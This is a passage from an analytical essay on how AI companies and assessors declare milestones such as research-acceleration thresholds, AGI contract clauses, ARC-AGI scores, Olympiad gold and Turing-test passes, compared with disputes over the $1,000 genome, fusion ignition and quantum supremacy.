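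METR's staff also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they are confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. An 80% share would still satisfy Anthropic's policy if the total reached 2, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up.

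Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than METR's report. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. From the public text, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also worked out what a doubling would mean for individual researchers:

1. Computing isn't growing faster, so algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. (Anthropic's 27-fold example gives exactly 3.)
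2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no extra computing, the rate of improvement grows only with the square root of labor. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold.

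Anthropic staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits. This agreement is limited evidence, because people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

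A twelvefold gain would also require AI to speed up nearly everything a researcher does. A reader of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that if half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and AI doesn't speed that half up, even instant coding only doubles output. By the same arithmetic, a twelvefold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least eleven-twelfths of the working day as it was before AI. METR's staff disagree about how to model this.

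AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

### The August report

METR also criticized how Anthropic had described its pace three months earlier. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

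"Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally accurate for 1.97, but it would also have been accurate for 1.1. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's judgment that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

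Consecutive editions of these reports are also hard to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated automation threshold among the changes since the previous report, so the two reports used different definitions of it.

### Safeguards without a finding

Developers sometimes apply safeguards without deciding that a model has reached the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its weapons threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

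OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. Under OpenAI's policy, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. For biology, "High" means giving meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High.

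This is a sensible way to deal with a threshold that nobody can test directly. A company can measure whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but it can't let volunteers finish building a weapon. If it applies safeguards too late, someone may get real help with a weapon, which is much worse than refusing some biologists' harmless questions because it applied them too early.

Precaution also depends on what the safeguards have to achieve, and a company can change that too. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for this level to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic applied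 it.

Doubt does not always lead to stricter safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons and the replacement of rare experts. It released Fable 5.1, its general version of the same model, with the biological safeguards it had already used for Fable 5.

OpenAI's policy has a higher level, "Critical", that requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the model had crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold. That judgment interrupted work on a major product, whereas Brockman's "AGI era" remark about the same model four weeks later did not lead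 to a pause.

### An intern at OpenAI, no speed-up at Google

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That September, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, gives figures for the work of OpenAI's agents in October. The agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

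A success rate that doubles in seven months is fast progress. Whether the agents qualify as interns depends on what one expects of interns, since the word doesn't imply a particular success rate. On a task of half a working day, the agents still failed slightly more often than they succeeded. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives Astra's working time as 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. In OpenAI's experience with real research, 50% reliability seems to come at a few hours at most, well below the 12-hour figure.

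The 46% also depends on which tasks the researchers choose to delegate. If they come to trust the agents and hand over harder work, the rate could stall even as the agents improve. It could also rise without any improvement in the agents, if the researchers learn to delegate only what the agents do well.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited the above-trend score of its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment in its organization.

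The three companies were measuring different things:

| Company | Declaration | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Acceleration threshold met, on expectations | Growth of a benchmark index, plus forecasts that it hasn't published |
| OpenAI | "Automated research intern" achieved | Share of delegated tasks that agents finish alone |
| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up | Growth of a benchmark index; share of code changes that need a person |

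OpenAI's figure doesn't contradict Google's, because agents can finish more tasks without making the company's models improve faster if those tasks weren't what held the research back. Anthropic and Google disagree more directly, since both looked at the growth of an index over time. Both may still be right about their own companies, because each built its own index and uses its own tools.

Google's safety policy also has thresholds for automated AI research. The 2025 version describes one as AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks both thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31% that Google will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

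Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu was less restrained in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is in tension with the October report, but unlike an entry of "reached" on a model card, an interview carries no obligations.

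### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and received rights to use its technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's page *Our structure* explained that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that its licenses and commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". The exception followed from OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which meant that no single company should own it.

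In its history of the clause, which was eventually removed, Huxiu writes that the contract never clearly defined AGI. That gave OpenAI's board a great deal of power over Microsoft, which had committed a total of $13 billion by 2023. In that year's deal, the companies reportedly added a definition of AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

An accountant could check a profit figure, but not whether a company had built "highly autonomous systems". But profit, like the company value in Huang's March test, has little to do with how general a system is. A company could build a system that outperforms people at most work and lose money on it because competitors had done the same. The definition suited Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing money and was far from $100 billion in profit.

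In October 2025, the companies announced a revised contract in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Any declaration of AGI by OpenAI would now be "verified by an independent expert panel", and less would depend on the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI, and its access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

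The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that nobody had said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply, and noted that neither chief executive seemed to believe in the concept. Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone. The panel was a real improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, but without criteria it would have had to define AGI while also deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, with billions of dollars depending on the result.

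OpenAI never triggered the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft. In February 2026, the companies jointly stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. In April, they removed the clause. Microsoft's license now runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
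|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | No clear definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| Added in 2023 | Reportedly, about $100 billion in profit | Not public | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | No published criteria | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Not needed | The calendar | Nothing |

Huxiu does not infer a motive from the sequence, since companies change contracts for many reasons. But OpenAI's executives could clearly now talk about AGI without affecting a contract, and they did not coordinate their answers. About a week before Brockman's briefing, Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI. At about the same time, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI.

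### Who gains from declaring early or late?

Under the original clause, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early because that would have cut off Microsoft's rights, so Microsoft was better off with a late declaration or none. Each had a reason to challenge the other's definition, and that conflict led to the panel.

Safety thresholds have no such counterparty. The developer sets the threshold, decides whether its models have reached it, and pays for the safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated member of staff make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The public would suffer from a late declaration but is not a party to any agreement on the threshold.

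Attaching safety duties or payments to a declaration usually gives a developer a reason to declare late. Safeguards cost money, delay releases and annoy customers. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless requests, and each blocked request gives a customer a small reason to try another company.

A precautionary declaration reduces this conflict, because the company gets credit for caution without having to prove or admit that its product is dangerous. Such a declaration is easiest to make once the safeguards are ready, so its timing may reflect the company's readiness rather than when the danger appears.

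Some declarations also serve as advertisements. OpenAI presented its research intern as a success. Its 2025 safety policy had defined "High" capability in AI self-improvement as having an effect equal to giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". An intern is more junior than that, but the goal and the threshold are stages of the same progress. OpenAI has a commercial reason to announce that progress and a reason to be slow to announce that it has reached the threshold, which triggers safeguards.

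Anthropic had several interests at stake in its declaration. A week later, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out plans to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as building AI that builds better AI. To an investor who shares that view, an announcement that research is about to double in speed is good news. But a prospectus also has to disclose serious risks, and a company that hides one can face lawsuits. METR had also just published its estimate, so silence would have looked odd. Illumina's interest in January 2014 was simpler, because announcing a $1,000 genome didn't require it to warn anyone.

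### What outside assessors could check

METR is the assessor with the most access to Anthropic, but its rights differed from one piece of work to the next:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.
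- For the assessment of acceleration, METR saw extensive internal data. Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that it had done so. By METR's account, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".
- For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested the model through the same kind of interface that customers use and received some information from Anthropic, which could then edit the text. METR signed off on the final version. It thought the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

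Anthropic said the redactions in the acceleration report were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, because a safety policy should keep methods for speeding up AI progress from spreading. But a company would also want to keep such methods from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

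Readers can therefore check that METR reached a conclusion and examine the benchmark index, but they have to trust METR for the rest. The redactions also covered forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its November 10 declaration partly on such forecasts, so the public has even less evidence for judging the declaration than for judging METR's estimate.

Anthropic's policy provides a partial remedy. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish comments on it, including whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

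## Does a test fixed in advance prevent the dispute?

Fixing a test in advance prevents only part of the dispute. Nobody can tailor a test to a result if its pass mark is already public, but people can still disagree about whether the system met the test's conditions, who was entitled to judge it, and whether passing shows what they wanted to know. Clearer rules and an agreed judge can settle the first two disagreements, but not whether the test was a good one.

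The Archon Genomics X Prize might have shown how much rules fixed in advance help prevent disputes in sequencing, but the foundation cancelled it before anyone competed. AI systems have taken several tests of this kind.

### An 85% pass mark and a $10,000 limit

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorizing old ones shouldn't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

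Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which offered a Grand Prize for an efficient, open-source program that scored 85%. It also ran a public leaderboard that admitted commercial models, as long as the computing for a test run cost no more than $10,000.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for a preview of the o3 model on 100 puzzles that were not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at reasoning through each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much computing. It therefore passed the 85% mark only by going far over the spending limit, and it could not have won the Grand Prize regardless of spending because it wasn't open source.

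Metaculus, a forecasting website, had asked when an AI would reach 85% on Chollet's puzzles. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) gives the answer as December 20, 2024. The headline question mentioned no spending limit, so the same run passed there but failed at ARC Prize.

Even the cheaper run's place on the leaderboard depended on an assumption. OpenAI had not put the preview on sale, so ARC Prize had to guess what its tokens would cost, and it changed the guess twice. In December 2024 it used a figure that works out to $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the much higher price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro. Multiplying the run's token counts by each price gives:

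| When ARC Prize used the price | Price per million tokens | Run that scored 75.7% | Run that scored 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $2,010 | $342,000 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $20,100 | $3,420,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | $456,000 |

The 87.5% run is far over the $10,000 limit in every row. The 75.7% run goes from under the limit to twice the limit and back under it, although the run itself had not changed. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) used the middle estimate of $200 per puzzle for the 75.7% run. It listed the 87.5% run at $20,000 per puzzle, although the token count implies about $34,000.

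ARC Prize seems to have failed to update one row in its latest revision. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772, but at $80 per million tokens the run would have cost $8,880.

OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, since those puzzles exist to teach the format. But ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

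Chollet called the result a breakthrough but said in the same post that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He suggested that AGI will be here when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This criterion is reasonable but has no pass mark, because someone might always think of another such task.

### The model that customers got

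OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the same 100 puzzles. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right, which is about 30% of the full set if missing answers count as wrong. ARC Prize refused to publish either figure as a score because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

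The December announcement accurately described the preview, but someone who bought o3 in the spring because it had "passed ARC" would have been using a model whose best official score at the time was 53%.

A model later passed the 85% mark within the spending limit, which settled the question of whether AI can solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles affordably. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle, or under $1,200 for 100.

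The Grand Prize remained unclaimed after the 2025 contest, and Chollet and colleagues kept it open for 2026. ARC Prize had moved the contest to a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which both official scores for the released o3 were below 3%. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle.

Outside the contest, scores were much higher. The company Poetiq built a harness that raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and its cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, contest entries may spend only $50 on 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Poetiq later reported 75% with GPT-5.2, above the 60% average of human testers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an observer's objection that a method tuned to these puzzles may not transfer to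 other problems. ARC Prize has since released ARC-AGI-3, the set of games at the center of the argument over GPT-6 Astra.

### Two gold medals, two sets of graders

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students get six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that score. Both models solved the first five problems. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), every AI failed the sixth.

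The lowest score for gold that year was 35, so losing a single point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. The choice of grader therefore mattered. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medalists mark its proofs. Google gave its proofs to the Olympiad's own coordinators, who used the same criteria as for the students.

Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that the official marking guidelines were not available to outsiders and that nobody could claim a medal without them. This is a fair objection to the word "gold", which means a score under a particular marking scheme, but a weaker one to the mathematics, because OpenAI published the proofs and anyone could check them.

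The companies also argued about when to announce their results. The organizers had asked AI developers to wait so that the students could be celebrated first. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had respected that request and waited for official verification. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the one organizer he had spoken to had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. Announcing first got OpenAI the headlines, but the timing doesn't affect whether the proofs were right.

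Official graders could not settle everything either. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed Google's score but said the organizers could not verify how much computing a company had used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why that matters by imagining a human team competing under different rules. Its leader could give the students several days per problem, let them work together, and submit only their best answers. If no answer was good enough, the leader could withdraw without anyone knowing the team had taken part. Under these conditions, a team that would normally miss bronze might reach gold.

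Both companies said they kept to the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. But that limit constrains a student much more than a machine, which can follow many lines of reasoning at once, as Google said its model did. The Olympiad's rules were written for people, who all have roughly the same resources.

The pass mark was also not fixed in advance. The organizers choose the gold score after marking, so that about one contestant in twelve gets gold. An AI that scored 35 in a year with easier problems could have missed gold.

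Forecasters had foreseen some of this. On Manifold, users bet play money on whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, a question on which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed. In the comments on the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one user wrote that the decision was "definitely up to Paul / Eliezer", but thought that testing a later model on the most recent problems should count if it had not seen them. Google's officially marked result, which came before the deadline, made the decision much easier.

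### What did GPT-4.5 pass?

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 without setting a pass mark. He did predict that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test close to Turing's description and published it in March 2025. They registered their plan in advance. Their 284 participants were students and people recruited online. Each judge had five minutes to question a person and a machine side by side. The machine won if the judge picked it as the person, so a machine indistinguishable from people would win half of its games.

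| System | Share of games in which judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Four of the six entries won at least 30% of games, which is enough to pass if Turing's prediction is treated as the pass mark. If a machine must do at least as well as chance, only the two entries that played a character pass.

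GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when it was instructed to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang, even though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. This supports the main objection to the test, that it now measures how well a machine can act like a casual stranger rather than how well it thinks. ELIZA, which mostly turns a person's own words back into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o, and nobody believes the two are equally intelligent. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems, not a direct measure of intelligence.

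The result still matters because conversation can touch on any subject, which is why Turing chose it. Until recently, no machine could keep up a conversation with a judge who was comparing it with a real person. The result also matters for fraud, where success depends on sounding like a person. But five minutes of small talk with a student leaves out most subjects, so the 73% is fairly weak support for the argument in *Nature* that AGI has arrived.

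Forecasters have tried to write a harder Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a Metaculus question that requires a two-hour conversation, including images and audio, with judges told to try to unmask the machine. Another Manifold market, on the year in which AGI arrives, requires a "high quality, adversarial" Turing test. After the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, traders were asked in a notice there whether that market should mirror the one with the adversarial Turing test.

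### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus made his bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, on December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. They expect ordinary adults to manage four of them, experts two, and only the most accomplished people the other four. Taken in the order of the list, these are:

- For ordinary adults: follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarize it without inventing anything; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
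- For experts: write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- For the most accomplished: write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction"; write "Oscar-caliber screenplays"; make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries"; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

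Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks refer to a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so AI must manage at least one of those for him to win. "Caliber" is a matter of taste, which is presumably why a panel of judges, whom both men must accept, has broad discretion to decide the bet.

Marcus put up $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, so Brundage had to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

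The two men thought about conditions more carefully than most. They allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so o3's 87.5% run would have been well within their limit. Ten separate specialized systems would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. Even so, they had to amend the tasks after publication. They specified that the obituaries should be of *New York Times* quality, which is a high standard for an ordinary adult. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited the proofs to ones that build on results already in computer-readable libraries. The AI now has to get 20 papers out of 20 right, and may need to consult extra pages, the number of which they have not yet set.

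At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". In September 2026, he wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. That post is quoted in a forum thread by gleem, *On Progress Toward AGI*.

That count may understate how close AI is, because the judges must decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, and Marcus and Brundage wrote that AI should not fail just because nobody has tried. Some tasks now look feasible or nearly so. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games without instructions, and it formalized and checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, as the AGI Society noted. Neither achievement meets the bet's terms, which require "almost any" video game and 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. But completed demonstrations will lag behind what is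 feasible, and the bet has a year left to run.

The bet also shows that people can use a fixed test to support a conclusion its terms don't cover. Marcus and Brundage agreed that passing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but not that failing them would show a lack of it. Nearly every human would fail them. When Marcus cited the tasks against Jensen Huang's declaration, he treated a test that could support a claim of AGI as if it could also refute one. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

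### Four criteria, three models

Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, 2026). Metaculus deals with this by combining several different kinds of test in its forecasting questions.

The easier of its two main questions opened in January 2020 and concerns "weakly general" AI. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chat programs. It must also work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice.

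In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, counted three of the four criteria as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires "a single unified software system", and these are three models. A later model could probably meet all three criteria, but someone would have to test it.

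An outsider would find it almost impossible to check the condition that a system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where old exams are easy to find. In 2020 the condition was a sensible way to keep developers from raising a system's score by training it on past exams. Read strictly, it might now disqualify every leading model for a reason that has little to do with mathematical ability.

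Forecasts for the two questions have moved at very different speeds:

| Question | Forecast in October 2025 | Forecast in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | October 2027 | September 2027 |
| General AI, with the two-hour Turing test | June 2033 | November 2030 |

The October figures come from Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the July figures come from Metaculus. Both questions were still open in July. Over those nine months, the forecast for the harder question moved two and a half years closer, while the forecast for the easier one moved by about six weeks. Forecasters may expect the video game and the paperwork to cause more delay than the abilities.

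The harder question includes building a model car from instructions, so a system without a body or a robot to control would fail it however well it reasoned. Some people think even this is too lenient. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a Manifold market with very few traders, stood at a 76% chance of yes. Its author worried that a rigid system that couldn't develop truly new abilities might still meet every criterion. The author will settle the market on whether they feel comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI.

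## Where does the comparison with the genome hold, and where does it break?

Disputes over a fusion experiment in 2022 and a quantum computer in 2019 suggest that the history of the $1,000 genome is not unusual, which removes one reason to doubt it as a guide to AI. In all three cases, people mostly agreed about what the machine had done and argued about what to count or what to compare it with.

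### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

On December 5, 2022, physicists at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired 192 laser beams at a target that held a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel. The beams delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of energy, and fusion in the fuel released 3.15 MJ, a little less than a kilowatt-hour. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) called it the first controlled fusion reaction to produce an energy gain. It also reported that the laser needed about 300 MJ from the grid and that only about 0.25 MJ reached the capsule. The size of the gain depends on which input is counted:

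- Energy reaching the capsule: 3.15 / 0.25 = 12.6
- Laser light reaching the target: 3.15 / 2.05 = 1.5
- Electricity from the grid: 3.15 / 300 = 0.01

*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) reports that researchers could not agree on what "ignition" meant, so a US National Academies review in 1997 chose the energy delivered by the laser as the benchmark. NIF's parent laboratory kept to that benchmark even when it was inconvenient. In August 2021, a shot met a different test, the Lawson criterion for ignition, which requires the fuel to heat itself faster than it loses heat, according to Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's laser fusion milestone ignites debate*. But the shot released only about 70% as much energy as the laser delivered, and the laboratory titled its account *At the Threshold of Ignition* (2022).

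At the 2022 announcement, an official also volunteered that the laser drew 300 MJ from the grid and explained that it was not designed to be efficient (transcribed in Rev, 2022).

NIF has since reached a record of 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13, in April 2025 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). That is well above the Academies' threshold. But a power company would care about whether the yield exceeds the energy drawn from the grid, and if a shot still draws about 300 MJ, the yield is about 35 times too small.

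### Google's quantum supremacy

"Quantum supremacy" is the point at which a quantum computer does something that no ordinary computer can do in practice. On October 23, 2019, Google announced that it had reached that point. Its Sycamore processor, with 53 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), had drawn a million samples from a randomly chosen quantum calculation in 200 seconds. Google estimated that the best supercomputer of the time, Summit, would need 10,000 years. The company's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) bases a 10,000-year estimate on timing 1,000 small pieces of the simulation on one processor core and extrapolating to a million cores.

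IBM, which had built Summit and had its own 53-qubit machine, estimated that Summit could do the calculation in 2.5 days. The company argued in *On "quantum supremacy"* that Google had not fully accounted for Summit's disk storage, and that by the original meaning of the term "this threshold has not been met." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in *Quantum supremacy* that IBM's method would need all of Summit and barely fit on its disks.

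*A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) notes that nobody ever ran IBM's simulation. But other researchers kept finding faster methods. One team completed the task in 15 hours in 2021. Google's *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023) estimated that a newer supercomputer could do it in 6 seconds. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a run that beat Sycamore, producing 3 million samples in 86 seconds, compared with Sycamore's 600 seconds.

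By then quantum computers had improved too. *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024) describes a Chinese processor whose hardest calculation would take a leading supercomputer an estimated 6.4 billion years. But such estimates have a poor record. Of the 11 claims of quantum advantage that LaRose lists, only three had faced no serious challenge.

### How much does the choice of count matter?

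The table compares how much each field's answer changes when a critic replaces the most favorable way of counting with a much less favorable one. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's estimates of how long a task it could handle.

| Claim | Favorable figure | Unfavorable figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a genome, January 2014 | $797 (reagents only) | $4,008 (NHGRI's average) | 5 |
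| Length of task for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes (50% reliability) | 27 minutes (80% reliability) | 11 |
| Fusion gain, December 2022 | 12.6 (energy at the capsule) | 0.01 (grid electricity) | 1,200 |
| Supercomputer time to match Sycamore, 2019 | 10,000 years (Google) | 2.5 days (IBM) | 1.5 million |

The rows measure different things, so the ratios are only a rough guide, but the genome dispute looks like the mildest of the four. Most of its factor of five came from timing, and by July 2015 the ratio had fallen to 1.7.

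### Comparing the two declarations

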